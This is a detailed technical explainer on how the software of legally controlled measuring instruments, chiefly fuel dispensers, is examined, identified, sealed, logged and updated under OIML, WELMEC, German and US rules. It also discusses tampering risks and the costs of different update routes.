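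| Functional tests of software | Tries out functions such as display, communication and protection of parameters | Normal and extended |
| Data flow analysis | Follows measurement data and commands through the source code | Extended |
| Code inspection | Reads through the source code | Extended |
| Module tests | Runs a single module with chosen inputs and checks its outputs | Extended |

No instrument needs every method for every requirement. To check the correctness of algorithms at the normal level, OIML recommends document analysis and measurement tests. At the extended level, it adds code inspection or module tests. For evidence and prevention of tampering, OIML recommends document analysis and functional tests of the software at both levels, so these requirements can be checked without source code.

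The software of most instruments is therefore approved without anyone outside the company reading it, but the measurement tests also test the software. When an examiner dispenses 20 litres into a calibrated vessel and the display is right, the pulse counting, calibration, volume conversion and rounding have all worked together. OIML accepts such results as verification of the software involved, including algorithms that correct for environmental influences or a sensor's uneven response, even though the tests were not primarily designed for that purpose. The method does not depend on the instrument's technology, so in principle it also works for a neural network with fixed weights, which nobody could assess by reading the code.

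Measurement tests have two limits. The first is that they cover only some operating conditions. Suppose an examiner tests a dispenser at five flow rates and three temperatures, which gives 15 combinations. In a mechanical meter, the error usually changes gradually between such points, so the examiner can infer a lot from 15 good results about the conditions in between. A program can behave differently at a single flow rate because of one faulty line, and the examiner will miss the fault unless one of the tests triggers it. Code inspection and module tests help find such faults.

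Tests also reveal little about what somebody could make the instrument do. A dispenser can measure accurately during testing and still accept a secret command that changes its calibration factor.

### The ban on hidden functions

OIML forbids hidden or undocumented functions and parameters in software under legal control. The manufacturer must attest that there are none, including commands and "backdoors" (secret ways into a system). OIML does not require a separate declaration that the documentation is correct and complete, but any country may.

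Examiners can only partly enforce this ban. At the normal level, they compare the documentation with the instrument's visible behaviour and, as WELMEC recommends, try some undocumented standard commands to check that the instrument rejects them. These trials find few hidden commands, and a deliberately hidden function may respond only to a date or an unusual sequence of key presses.

A command interpreter helps because the examiner can concentrate on the one module that all outside commands have to pass through. But WELMEC's solution also requires that there be no hidden commands, and without the source code the examiner has to take the manufacturer's word for that.

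In class E, the examiner has the source code but still has to confirm that it matches the program in the instrument. A skilled programmer can also disguise a hidden function as an ordinary mistake. For most instruments, the ban on hidden functions is therefore mainly a legal obligation. If inspectors later discover a backdoor, the authorities can hold the manufacturer responsible for its false attestation.

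### AI tools for examiners

Language models may take over some of the reading. Litzinger and colleagues (2025) work on models that check manufacturers' documents. Such a model could help compare long texts, for instance by finding a command that is in an interface description but missing from the list of effects, but it cannot find a function that the manufacturer has left out of every document.

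Machine-checked proofs could give stronger evidence. In formal verification, a person or an AI model writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a separate program checks every step. Unlike a test, a proof can cover all the inputs within its stated limits. Formal verification used to take too much work for ordinary instruments. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

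That cost is falling, because AI models can now write many of these proofs. Trying to prove a program correct also often reveals bugs in it.

A fuel dispenser's manufacturer might prove that no command from the loyalty scheme can change the calibration factor, which spot checks cannot establish. The examiner would still have to check that the proof covers the right property and the code that runs in the dispenser. Measurement tests would also remain necessary, because a proof about the software cannot rule out a worn flow sensor.

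### What the certificate contains

Measurement tests and software examination usually produce separate reports. An evaluator combines them and decides whether the notified body can issue a certificate. Following OIML, WELMEC expects the certificate to include at least:

- the software identification of every approved version, and how to display it on an instrument in use
- the software modules under legal control, and a general description of their functions
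- the risk class
- the seals, event counters, audit trails and other protection, and how to check them
- the operating system or other environment that the software needs
- the hardware and software interfaces
- the components, their location in the instrument and any protection they need
- whether the instrument supports remote verification (checks over a data connection) or traced updates, which require no new verification.

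Much of this list is for inspectors, who normally have neither the source code nor the manufacturer's full documentation. If a dispenser displays a software version that is not on its certificate, the inspector knows that nobody has approved that version for this type. The risk class also shows how deep the examination went.

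## Identifying the software, sealing it and recording changes

Comparing the software version on a dispenser's display with the one on its certificate is useful only if every version has its own identification and nobody can replace the program without changing the displayed identification. The manufacturer therefore has to identify the software, seal it and, in many designs, keep a log of every change.

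### Reading the identification

Under OIML's rules, any change to the software, however small, requires a new identification. This identification must be readable while the instrument is in service. The instrument can show it at start-up, during operation or on command. An instrument without a display or printer sends it to another legally relevant component that has one.

A software identification can have several parts, as long as at least one is dedicated to the legal purpose. OIML gives the example of a flow computer with the version number A.Y.Z, where A identifies the core software that counts pulses, Y the volume conversion (none, to 15 °C or to 20 °C) and Z the language of the user interface. A new translation changes only Z. If A has changed, the inspector knows that the manufacturer has altered the pulse counting.

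A dispenser with an operating system also needs an identifier for the system's configuration. On a Unix-type system, the identifier covers the kernel modules, installed packages, user privileges, file permissions and access to interfaces. The manufacturer can combine these into one checksum.

WELMEC treats the use of confusing software identifiers as a form of attack. A dispenser might display the version of its advertising player where the inspector expects the version of the measuring program, or a manufacturer might give two different programs the same identifier. Two programs can also end up with the same identifier by accident, if a programmer corrects one line of the rounding routine and forgets to raise the version number.

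Some simple instruments cannot display or transmit a software identification. They may carry it as a permanent imprint on the outside, but only if nobody can change the software without also changing the hardware.

### What a matching identification proves

A version string is text a programmer types into the program. A checksum or cryptographic hash is a number calculated from the program file, so it normally changes whenever the file does. OIML accepts a version string at the normal risk level. At the raised level, the instrument calculates a checksum of its own executable code and displays it in place of the version string or beside it.

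| Identification | What a match with the certificate proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version string | The program displays the approved text | An altered program can display the same text |
| 32-bit checksum | The file has almost certainly not changed by accident | An attacker can construct an altered file with the same checksum |
| Cryptographic hash | The file is the approved one, as long as the hash function remains secure | The program may display a stored number without calculating it |

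The 32-bit checksum in OIML's and WELMEC's examples is CRC-32. It is the remainder from dividing the file, read as one long binary number, by a fixed 33-bit number, using a simplified division in which nothing is carried from one digit to the next. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible remainders, so a random change to the file goes unnoticed about once in 4.3 billion cases, which is ample protection against a failing memory chip.

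It is poor protection against a person. Because the division involves no carrying, the effect of a change depends only on which bits somebody flips, and not on the rest of the file. For files of equal length:

CRC(M ⊕ D) = CRC(M) ⊕ R(D)

Here M is the original file, D marks the bits to flip, ⊕ means flipping them, and R(D) is the remainder of D alone. An attacker needs changes for which R(D) is zero, and can get them by rewriting the litre calculation, working out how this shifts the remainder, and setting four unused bytes elsewhere in the file to cancel the shift. An ordinary computer does this in well under a second.

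In risk classes C and D, WELMEC requires CRC-32 to begin from a secret start value, even against attackers with limited access. This helps less than it appears to, because the start value affects the checksums of the original and altered files equally and so cancels out. An attacker with a copy of the program can make an altered file with the same checksum without knowing the start value. The protection therefore depends mainly on whatever keeps the attacker away from the memory.

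A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is designed so that an attacker has no faster way than guessing to find another file with the same hash. It has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so an attacker testing a billion billion files per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to find a match by guessing. Two of the properties that OIML lists as necessary for a cryptographic hash matter here. "Second preimage resistance" means that an outsider cannot find a different program with the same hash as the approved one. "Collision resistance" means that a manufacturer cannot prepare two programs with the same hash, have the harmless one approved and sell the other. The method works for any file, including one that holds the weights of a neural network.

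Even a good hash won't reveal a changed program if the attacker can also replace the reference value. The certificate avoids this problem because it holds a copy of the reference value outside the instrument. For comparisons inside the instrument, WELMEC suggests combining the hash with a secret key or using a digital signature. The advantage of a signature is that the instrument needs only the public key to check it, so an attacker who reads the instrument's memory finds nothing that helps to sign a false program.

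### Seals made of wire, switches and software

A software identification shows which program is installed, but most ways to cheat with a dispenser, such as changing the calibration factor, do not require a new program. A seal therefore has to cover such parameters as well as the software.

A traditional wire seal shows whether somebody has opened the housing, but not how often or what they did inside. It also works only if somebody looks at it. WELMEC makes the instrument's user, here the station owner, responsible for checking periodically that hardware seals are unbroken.

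A sealed switch protects the memory more directly. The switch controls the electrical input that allows writing to the memory chip, and the manufacturer seals it in the "off" position. Software cannot override it, and OIML adds that the circuit must prevent anyone from bypassing the switch by short-circuiting the contacts. To change a parameter, a technician has to travel to the dispenser, break the seal and move the switch. This protection is very strong, but it rules out changes over a data connection.

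A software seal allows changes but leaves evidence of them. The simplest kind is an event counter, a number that nobody can reset and that goes up by one whenever somebody changes a protected parameter. Suppose the counter shows 7 when an official verifies a fuel dispenser and marks that number on its plate. Somebody later raises the calibration factor by 1% over a weekend, so that the dispenser shows more fuel than it delivers, and then restores the old value. An inspector who then carries out a test delivery will find nothing wrong, but the counter will show 9 because two changes have occurred since the verification. The dispenser then counts as unverified, just as if its wire seal were broken, and needs a new verification and a new number on its plate.

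The counter must not be able to restart from zero. A one-byte counter could hold only the values 0 to 255, so 254 further changes would bring it from 9 back to 7, and a short program could make those changes in seconds. WELMEC therefore requires protection against overflow and tells examiners to test it by trying to make the counter overflow.

An event counter doesn't show what changed or when, so an inspector who finds it at 9 can't tell whether someone committed fraud over a weekend or a technician tried twice to correct a drifting meter. WELMEC doesn't accept event counters for parameters that users are allowed to set, because a legitimate change would make the dispenser unverified, so the instrument needs an audit trail for these parameters.

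### What the audit trail records

In the weekend fraud, an audit trail would show that the factor went from 1.000 to 1.010 on Friday and back to 1.000 on Monday.

For changes that are not meant to cause a new verification, WELMEC's core requirement R3 sets the minimum entries. OIML asks for more detail:

| Event | WELMEC R3 | OIML |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter change | Time and parameter | Time, parameter, old value, new value and, if applicable, the source of the change |
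| Software change | Time, identification before and after and, if available, the source | The same, plus whether the update succeeded |

If the log recorded only the time and the name of the parameter, without the old and new values, an inspector would know that somebody had changed the calibration factor twice, but could not tell whether the dispenser had over-read by 1% or by 0.01% in between. For the raised risk level, OIML describes a design that also records who made the change. A technician has to insert a smart card and enter its PIN before the instrument opens the parameter menu, and the log stores the card's identity.

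The log is part of the legally relevant software, and nobody may delete or inadmissibly alter its entries. Under WELMEC's solution, the instrument regularly checks the log for changes and, if it finds any, displays a message and stops measuring. Nobody can clear the log without leaving evidence, such as a broken seal.

A common way to detect altered entries is to store a hash of the previous entry with each new one. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored with the next entry. Deleting the newest entries would still leave a valid, shorter chain, so the instrument also has to keep the latest hash or the number of entries in a better-protected place.

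Software updates put the log at particular risk, because the new program could overwrite it or treat it differently. OIML forbids erasing or exchanging the audit trail or the event counter's value during an update. In one of its examples, the manufacturer never updates the module that maintains the log, so that this module can serve as a fixed "trust anchor" for everything else, but this also means that any bug in the module remains.

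### Trustworthy time stamps

Someone could make a change to the calibration factor appear older than the last verification by first setting the dispenser's clock back a year. OIML therefore requires an internal clock in every instrument that uses time stamps, and says that setting the clock may also need protection. The instrument may set its clock automatically only from the country's legal time, and only if it can confirm that the signal is authentic. The committees for each kind of instrument decide when the log must record that the clock was set.

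Most entries do not need a very precise time. A quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by about 10 minutes after a year, which hardly matters to an inspector who wants to know in which week an update took place. A clock that fails or runs at the wrong speed is a bigger problem. One of OIML's designs for the raised risk level uses a second quartz crystal to count seconds independently. The software compares the two clocks once a day, and if the difference exceeds a set limit, it reacts as it would to any other error.

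WELMEC also accepts a dispenser without a calendar if it has a timer that only counts upwards and the certificate includes instructions for converting the timer's value into days.

### How much the log must hold

For software updates that need no new verification, OIML requires a log with enough capacity to trace every update between at least two successive verifications or inspections. Suppose a manufacturer updates a dispenser every month and an official verifies it every two years. The log must then hold 24 entries for successful updates. The instrument must also record every failed attempt, so if one attempt in four fails, the log must hold 32 entries. It also needs room for parameter changes, and for the additional updates if the official arrives six months late.

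The number of failures has no natural limit, since a faulty server might send the same damaged file thousands of times. WELMEC therefore requires a limit on update attempts within a given period, but doesn't specify a number. With a limit of five a day, the log could receive at most 3,650 update entries in two years. An entry of 100 bytes can hold the time, two 32-byte hashes, the result and the source of the update. The entries would then take up at most 365 kilobytes, so memory is rarely a good reason to keep the log short.

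A log can still fill up, and the rules differ on what should happen then. OIML offers two choices:

- **Delete the oldest entry.** The dispenser continues to work normally, but somebody could change the calibration factor and then make hundreds of harmless changes until the evidence disappears.
- **Refuse further changes.** The evidence survives, but nobody can install an update, or change a parameter without breaking a seal, until somebody has dealt with the log.

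WELMEC's ready-made solution is stricter. When the log is full, the software prevents further actions, which usually means the instrument stops measuring. The software also refuses any update that would delete existing evidence. This protects the record best, but a fault in the manufacturer's update server could put a dispenser out of service, and a saboteur could exploit the rule to shut down a filling station. Documents for particular kinds of instrument can contain different rules, including whether a log may overwrite its oldest entries, which WELMEC's main guide leaves open.

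### Checking the software at start-up and during use

Seals and logs record the changes that the software detects. A faulty memory chip, or an attacker who writes to the memory directly, would not trigger an entry. WELMEC's core requirement R2 therefore also includes periodic checks.

In OIML's basic design, the manufacturer calculates a checksum of the program and the legally relevant parameters in advance and stores it in the instrument. At every start-up, the instrument repeats the calculation and compares the two values. If they differ, the software stops. At the raised risk level, the instrument uses a cryptographic hash instead of a checksum. The stored value has to change with every permitted update or adjustment, or the instrument would not start afterwards.

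A check at start-up is enough for a shop scale that somebody switches on each morning. A heat or electricity meter may run for years without a restart, so it has to repeat the check at regular intervals. If a check suggests an error, the meter should not simply stop, because heat or electricity would continue to flow uncounted and the reading would then certainly be wrong. In OIML's example for such instruments, the meter displays an error message or switches on a failure indicator, and records the time in an error log.

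A fuel dispenser is easier to stop, because a motorist can complete the purchase at another pump. WELMEC gives the manufacturer three options for handling a significant defect that the dispenser's checks detect during a delivery. The dispenser can correct the fault automatically, switch off only the faulty device if the rest still meets the rules, or cut off the flow and let people retrieve the last reliable result.

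The rules are stricter after an inadmissible change to the software or the parameters. The instrument must switch off its indications and make clear that its results are invalid, and it must also mark its inscriptions as invalid or delete them. If the instrument still has an uncorrupted version of the program, WELMEC allows it to use that version instead.

Altered software could go undetected between these checks. A dispenser that checks itself only at start-up and then runs for three months could operate with altered software for most of that time. WELMEC leaves the interval between checks to the documents for each kind of instrument.

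### When the reporting software is itself false

All of these software methods have a serious weakness, because the program that displays the hash, increases the counter and writes the log is the one an attacker would want to replace. The attacker could write a new program that displays the approved hash as fixed text, holds the event counter at 7 and leaves its own installation out of the audit trail. A more careful attacker could keep a copy of the original program in spare memory and calculate the hash from that. In either case, an inspector who relied on the display would find nothing wrong with the dispenser.

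The chain of checks has to begin with something the attacker cannot change by software alone, because the attacker could also replace any improved software.

Physical seals are the oldest protection against a false program. The manufacturer can seal the housing, or fix the memory chip to the circuit board under a separate seal, so that nobody can exchange the chip without leaving a trace. During the examination, WELMEC expects the examiner to try to open the housing or remove the seal without visible damage. If the seal is intact and every data connection is also protected, nobody can have installed a false program, so the inspector can trust the display.

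This breaks down if the attacker can start the dispenser's computer with a different program, for instance from a USB stick. Where an instrument needs protection during start-up, OIML forbids starting from open interfaces and requires the manufacturer to protect the start-up settings. In its design for the raised risk level, each program checks the next one before handing over control:

1. A security chip checks the digital signature of the boot loader.
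2. The boot loader checks the operating system.
3. The operating system checks the measuring program and starts it.

If someone has altered any of these programs, its signature no longer matches and the start-up fails. The security chip is called a hardware root of trust because all the other checks depend on it and nothing checks the chip itself. WELMEC also accepts, as the root of trust, a protected area within the main processor or a secure element, which is a tamper-resistant chip like the one on a bank card. For risk class D, a security chip needs independent certification. In a simpler design, the manufacturer locks the start-up settings with a password and places a hardware seal over the boot loader. The boot loader then checks the operating system against a reference value.

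Checking a signature at start-up proves who released the program, but not that anybody approved it. A manufacturer could sign a version it never submitted to a notified body, and the dispenser would start normally. The inspector therefore still has to compare the software's identification with the certificate. OIML mentions a stronger arrangement in which a trustworthy institution, such as the authority that issues the certificate, signs the software. If the instrument accepted only that signature, an unapproved version would not start.

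Signatures also protect only the stored program. If a flaw in the measuring program lets an attacker alter it in working memory, the dispenser will run the altered version until the next restart, even though every signature was valid when the dispenser started. In one method of remote verification, an outside computer makes such an alteration harder to hide by requesting a freshly calculated checksum from the instrument.

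Finally, genuine software can calculate a wrong result from false data. If somebody fits a device between the flow sensor and the processor that adds pulses, the hash, the counter and the log will all be correct, but the customer will pay for fuel they did not receive. A seal on the cable or a test delivery can reveal this, but examining the software cannot.

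## Updating the software of an instrument in use

Manufacturers often have good reason to replace the software in a fuel dispenser they have already sold, for instance to correct a calculation or close a security hole. OIML describes two ways to do this. After a verified update, the dispenser must pass a new verification before anyone may sell fuel with it. In a traced update, the dispenser itself checks, installs and logs the new version and needs no new verification.

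Both update routes allow only software versions that conform to the approved type and appear on its certificate. A traced update therefore removes the need to visit each dispenser, but an examiner must still assess the new version before the manufacturer sends it out, however secure the data connection is.

### Adding a version to the certificate

Suppose version 2.1 of a dispenser's program cuts off fractions of a cent instead of rounding the price. For 20.37 litres at €1.799 per litre, the exact price is €36.64563, so the dispenser shows €36.64 when it should show €36.65. The manufacturer corrects the fault in version 2.2.

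The MID requires the manufacturer to inform the notified body of any modification to the type that may affect its compliance. If the notified body approves the modification, it issues an addition to the original certificate.

VDE FNN's *Mess- und Eichrecht modernisieren, Digitalisierung der Energiewende beschleunigen*, a June 2026 position paper, describes how a new software version for electricity meters is certified. VDE FNN is the forum for grid technology within VDE, a German electrical engineering association. The manufacturer submits sample meters, and a laboratory tests the new version on them. The manufacturer must also show that installing and activating the new version does not affect measurement quality. The revised certificate then lists the version with its checksum. According to VDE FNN, even a change to what the display shows leads to a revised certificate.

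American certificates have sometimes been less strict. Gibson (2026), in *Software Versioning*, explains that the National Type Evaluation Program, which issues them, has for many years added "or higher" to some version numbers. It has done this for software that runs on ordinary operating systems such as Windows or Android, including many point-of-sale systems. A certificate for "14.3.21.05 or higher" also covers versions written after the examination. The programme is now removing the phrase, which Gibson says creates challenges for manufacturers and regulators.

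### The verified update

Once version 2.2 is on the certificate, a verified update of the dispenser could proceed as follows:

1. A technician takes the dispenser out of service, notes its calibration factor and breaks the seal that protects the program.
2. The technician installs version 2.2 from a laptop, or activates a copy that the dispenser has already downloaded.
3. The technician checks that the installation has succeeded and that the display shows the new software identification.
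4. An official or another authorised person verifies the dispenser.
5. The verifier renews the seals and marks, and the station can sell fuel again.

OIML allows the manufacturer to load the software remotely, but recommends having someone on site to check the installation. The update must not take effect until someone has broken a physical or electronic seal, so it is easy to recognise a dispenser that has new software but has not been verified again.

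In step 4, the verifier checks the version number. OIML also expects the verifier to check that the configuration matches the certificate, that nothing connected to the dispenser can inadmissibly influence it, and that the calibration factor and other device-specific parameters are correct. A test delivery can show whether the new program still gives the right result with the old calibration factor.

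Reinstalling version 2.1 after a memory fault would count as a repair, but OIML classes the change to version 2.2 as a modification. National law may require verification in both cases.

### The traced update

In a traced update, the dispenser takes over most of the technician's work:

1. **Consent.** If national law requires it, the station owner agrees to the update, for example by pressing a button.
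2. **Loading.** The dispenser downloads version 2.2 and stores it without activating it. Version 2.1 remains installed.
3. **Integrity check.** The dispenser calculates a hash of the new file and compares it with the hash that came with the file.
4. **Authentication.** The dispenser uses the manufacturer's public key to check the digital signature.
5. **Installation.** The dispenser stops selling fuel and installs version 2.2.
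6. **Logging.** The dispenser records the update in its audit trail.
7. **Activation.** Version 2.2 takes over, and the dispenser returns to service.

The hash check detects a damaged download, while the signature check also detects deliberate changes by an attacker who has replaced both the file and its hash.

Once an update begins, it must run automatically. If the dispenser switches off any protection to install the update, it must switch that protection back on immediately afterwards, even if the installation fails. WELMEC accepts a design in which one group of modules manages the updates and can never be updated itself. It offers the traced update as a ready-made solution for risk classes B to D, so the manufacturer of a class E instrument has to justify its own design.

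An instrument cannot measure while it installs new software. A dispenser can wait until no customer is using it, but water keeps flowing through a water meter. At 1,500 litres an hour, 25 litres would go uncounted each minute. WELMEC therefore limits the installation in a water meter to one minute, unless the manufacturer takes other steps, such as installing the software when consumption is low.

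### A successful update and a failed one

Suppose the manufacturer sends version 2.2 to two dispensers at night. The first receives the genuine file. On the way to the second, somebody alters the litre calculation in the file and replaces the accompanying hash to match. The integrity check therefore succeeds on both dispensers, but the signature does not fit the altered file. The two audit trails could contain these entries:

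| Field | First dispenser | Second dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| Start of update | 12 May, 02:10:04 | 12 May, 02:10:06 |
| Previous version | 2.1, hash 7C41… | 2.1, hash 7C41… |
| Version received | 2.2, hash E90B… | "2.2", hash 51D8… |
| Source | Manufacturer's server | Unconfirmed |
| Result | Success | Failure: invalid signature |
| Version now installed | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| End of update | 12 May, 02:13:40 | 12 May, 02:11:15 |

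The second dispenser discards the file. OIML then lets the manufacturer choose whether the dispenser continues with the old version or switches to an inoperable mode, in which it can only resume the download or show an error.

For this update, continuing with version 2.1 is the better choice. That version is still on the certificate, and its rounding fault costs the station less than a cent per sale. If a damaged file could stop a dispenser, anyone able to interfere with the connection could close the station. Stopping the dispenser makes more sense when the old version has a fault that gives a wrong volume.

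A valid signature proves who released the program but, like the start-up check, does not prove that anyone approved it. An attacker could also send an old version that the manufacturer signed years ago and that has a known security hole. The file would pass both checks, and OIML's rules for traced updates do not require the dispenser to check that it is newer than the installed version. A manufacturer can prevent this by programming the dispenser to refuse lower version numbers.

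### Changes that need a verified update

OIML says that a traced update must not affect existing parameters. If an update concerns device-specific parameters, especially calibration parameters, it should be a verified update. An examiner can test version 2.2 on a few sample dispensers, but the calibration factor compensates for small differences between individual flow sensors, so its correct value for one dispenser can be established only by measuring with that dispenser. OIML has separate provisions for parameters that an instrument adjusts by learning.

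Type-specific parameters, by contrast, are the same in every instrument of a type, and OIML counts them as part of the software, so an examiner can assess a new value together with the new version. However, OIML's rule does not mention this distinction, so a cautious manufacturer would have the certificate state which values a traced update may replace.

An update can also change a parameter's effect without changing its value. Suppose a dispenser's sensor produces 100 pulses per litre, and version 2.1 of the software multiplies the number of pulses by a calibration factor of 0.0100. If version 2.2 discards very short pulses to filter out electrical noise, it may also discard one real pulse per litre from a worn sensor. The dispenser would then show 0.99 litres for each litre delivered. Comparing the parameters before and after the update would not reveal this error, because the factor is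 still 0.0100.

The examination of version 2.2 might miss this fault if the sample dispensers have new sensors. OIML lets the committees for each kind of instrument prescribe tests to show that a traced update does not affect the parameters, but the only sure way to find such a fault is to measure with used instruments before and after the update.

### Germany: approval by sample

The MID governs how an instrument comes onto the market and leaves it to the member states to regulate updates to instruments in use. The 2026 amendment did not create a common procedure for such updates, so national rules still determine whether a German filling station can use a traced update.

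Germany has a voluntary procedure that combines a traced update with a test of a few instruments. According to the official reasons for the regulation, published by the Bundestag, the alternative is to verify every updated instrument individually.

The *Verfahrensanweisung Softwareaktualisierung* (2022) of AGME, the working group of the German states' metrology authorities, sets out the steps for updating the software of an instrument in use. It gives fuel dispensers as an example of the instruments an application can cover. The instrument's user, a representative or the manufacturer can apply, but the user must consent to the update. The applicant needs a conformity assessment body to confirm that the instrument is suitable for updates and that the type still meets the essential requirements with the new software.

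The authority then forms a separate lot for each old software version, unless the conformity certificate allows it to combine them, and selects instruments for testing:

| Instruments in the lot | Tested | Spares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 to 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 7 | 4 |
| More than 10,000 | 15 | 6 |

The authority, or somebody under its direct supervision, tests each selected dispenser before and after the update. The error may shift by no more than half the error limit for verification. For a 20-litre delivery with a limit of 100 ml, the permitted shift is 50 ml. A dispenser that over-reads by 20 ml before the update and by 80 ml afterwards fails because its error has shifted by 60 ml, even though 80 ml is within the limit. If the new software is meant to shift the error, the conformity certificate must state the amount, and the authority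 takes it into account.

The authority also reads the log and compares the parameters. It may substitute a spare for a dispenser that was already faulty or damaged before the update, but not for one that fails afterwards. After a failure, the applicant must explain the cause. If the explanation points to something other than the new software, the authority can repeat the test, normally with twice as many instruments. If all the selected instruments pass, it approves the update for the whole lot. If a lot spans several states, the other authorities have two weeks to agree.

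Seven tests are enough to find a fault that affects every dispenser, as a programming error usually does, but they could easily miss one that affects only some, such as those with worn sensors in the example above. If version 2.2 measured wrongly on one dispenser in ten, the probability of all seven passing would be 0.9⁷, or 48%. A fault would have to affect about 35% of dispensers for the sample to have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

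### The United States and other countries

American rules start from the seal. NIST's handbook assigns dispensers to three categories according to how somebody can change their settings:

| Category | Access to the settings | Required protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only at the dispenser | Physical seal or event counters |
| 2 | Remote, but only after somebody enables it with hardware at the dispenser | The hardware needs a physical seal or event counters |
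| 3 | Remote, with at most a password | Event logger |

NCWM's *Block 3 Review Table Category 3 Method of Sealing Paragraphs* (2026), a working document of the body that adopts amendments to the handbook, gives the details for the third category. The logger must record the event number, the parameter, the date and time, and the new value. It must hold ten times as many records as the dispenser has sealable parameters, up to 1,000, so a dispenser with 20 of them needs room for 200 records.

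NIST's *Handbook 44 Section 1* (2026) treats an update to "metrologically significant" software, meaning software that affects the measurement, as a sealable event, like a change to the calibration. It also prohibits the use of software that does not conform to the approved type. The update must either require breaking a physical seal or appear in the electronic record. The fields in a category 3 record suit a changed setting better than a new program, because they omit the previous version, the source and the result of the update. State law determines whether an official must test the dispenser before it returns to service.

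Canada is closer to OIML's model. Measurement Canada plans to introduce requirements under which devices approved for traced updates can receive new legally relevant software without another verification. It has scheduled the requirements to start in 2026 but has not specified the day or month.

Austria is more restrictive. The provisions published by JUSLINE, a legal database, allow an update only if it is needed to correct software errors that can cause wrong measurements. The new software must not extend what the instrument can do, and the applicant must describe the specific error to the federal metrology office. The rounding correction in version 2.2 would probably qualify, but a new payment function in the legally relevant software would not.

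### What it costs to update 10,000 dispensers

The difference between the two routes is largest for a big fleet. The following comparison uses assumed prices:

- The examination of version 2.2 costs €50,000 by either route.
- A visit costs €200, including the technician's work, the verification and new seals.
- The hardware for secure updates adds €10 to the price of each dispenser.
- Distribution over the network costs €20,000 per update.
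- The traced update fails on 2% of the dispensers, which then need a visit.
- The German application costs €5,000, and each of the 14 measurement tests (seven before the update and seven after) costs €300.

| Cost | Verified update | Traced update | Traced update with German approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination of version 2.2 | €50,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Hardware for secure updates | – | €100,000 | €100,000 |
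| Distribution | – | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Visits | €2,000,000 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Application and sample tests | – | – | €9,200 |
| **Total** | **€2,050,000** | **€210,000** | **€219,200** |

The traced update costs about a tenth as much as the verified update, and the next one would be cheaper because the dispensers would already have the hardware. The German sample tests add less than €1 per dispenser. Even if a visit cost only €50, the verified update would be more than twice as expensive as either alternative. For a fleet of 100 dispensers, however, if the examination and distribution still cost the same, the verified update would cost €70,000 and the traced update without sample tests €71,400.

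The verified update is also much slower. If a technician can update four dispensers a day, a team of 25 would need 100 working days, or about five months, to update the fleet. The company could avoid most of the extra visits by waiting for each dispenser's next scheduled verification. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *MessEV* (2025), the German regulation on measurement and verification, sets a default period of two years, extended to the end of the calendar year, so some dispensers might keep version 2.1 for almost three years.

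That delay is tolerable for a rounding fault, but even five months is too long to leave open a security hole that lets an outsider change the calibration factor.

### Security patches and slow approval

A dispenser with a known security hole can be manipulated until it is patched, but a hurried patch may introduce a measurement error in every dispenser at once. This conflict arises often because security patches for the operating system's kernel also need approval.

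Germany has an urgent procedure for updates that fix confirmed security holes. The applicant must have applied for the standard procedure and needs a provisional certificate from PTB, the national metrology institute, and confirmation of the hole from a competent IT security body. The authority then has four working days to decide, and can extend the deadline once in difficult cases. If it misses the deadline, the update is provisionally approved by law, even if nobody has tested the sample. AGME expects the authority to test the usual number of instruments if possible, and at least one if time is short.

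The four-day period begins only when the authority has all the documents, so the time that PTB and the security body need comes before it. The instruments' users also bear a considerable risk, because if the update later fails the standard procedure, they may no longer use any of the updated instruments for purposes under legal control. The owner of 10,000 dispensers could fix a security hole in a week and lose the use of all of them a few months later.

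The rules are less strict for smart meter gateways, the devices that collect readings from electricity meters and send them to the grid operator and supplier. Under AGME's 2022 procedure, an operator could update gateways before having the sample tested if waiting would endanger security. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Vierte Verordnung zur Änderung der Mess- und Eichverordnung* (2024), an amending regulation, relaxed the rules further. According to the Regierungspräsidien Baden-Württemberg, an update no longer ends a gateway's verification early if the operator follows the prescribed procedure. VDE FNN reports that operators no longer need the state authorities' approval for each update. Instead, the gateway's administrator uses the gateway's self-test to check that it works properly.

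VDE FNN wants the same freedom for electricity meters. It argues that sample tests in the field only repeat the work of a notified body, which has already tested the new version in the laboratory. In its view, manufacturers can change the source code of additional functions without affecting the measurement. It also wants to abolish the user consent requirement, so that companies can update meters before installing them.

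AGME's procedure gives a reason to treat gateways differently from instruments such as electricity meters and fuel dispensers. It describes gateways as purely digital devices without analogue sensors, whose measurements do not drift. A self-test can confirm that a gateway still stores, signs and assigns its data correctly, but it cannot confirm that a meter or dispenser measures accurately, because that requires comparison with a known quantity. In the default risk class C, the examiner also normally does not see the source code, and so cannot confirm that the manufacturer has not changed how the instrument measures.

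VDE FNN's case is strongest for changes that a manufacturer can isolate from the measuring program. Thiel argues more broadly that verification and surveillance bodies should oversee updates to products already in use. The two positions are compatible if authorities concentrate their sample tests on updates that could affect the measurement and rely on the notified body's examination for the rest.

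Manufacturers can also design instruments so that fewer patches need approval. If a fuel dispenser has a separate communication processor outside legal control, the manufacturer may immediately replace the software most exposed to the internet. If a security flaw is found in the measuring program, the station can disconnect the dispenser from the network and continue to sell fuel while the examiner assesses the patch.

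## Checking instruments in service, and how approved instruments have failed

Inspectors have to check whether a particular fuel dispenser still measures correctly after several years at a filling station, because neither a valid certificate nor a secure update procedure shows this.

### Inspecting a dispenser

OIML's verification procedure in D 31 starts with the documents and then covers the software and its parameters. For a fuel dispenser, an inspection could consist of these steps:

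| Step | What the inspector does | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Checks that it is valid and that the dispenser matches its description | An unapproved model or component | Changes inside the housing |
| Seals | Checks that every required seal is in place and intact | Physical access to the memory or the adjustment | Software loaded over a data connection, or a forged seal |
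| Software identification | Compares the displayed identification with the certificate | An unapproved version | A false program that displays the approved identification |
| Parameters | Compares the settings with the allowed range and earlier records | An implausible calibration factor | A plausible factor that is wrong for this dispenser |
| Audit trail | Reads the changes since the last verification | A temporary change that somebody later reversed | Changes that bypassed the logging software |
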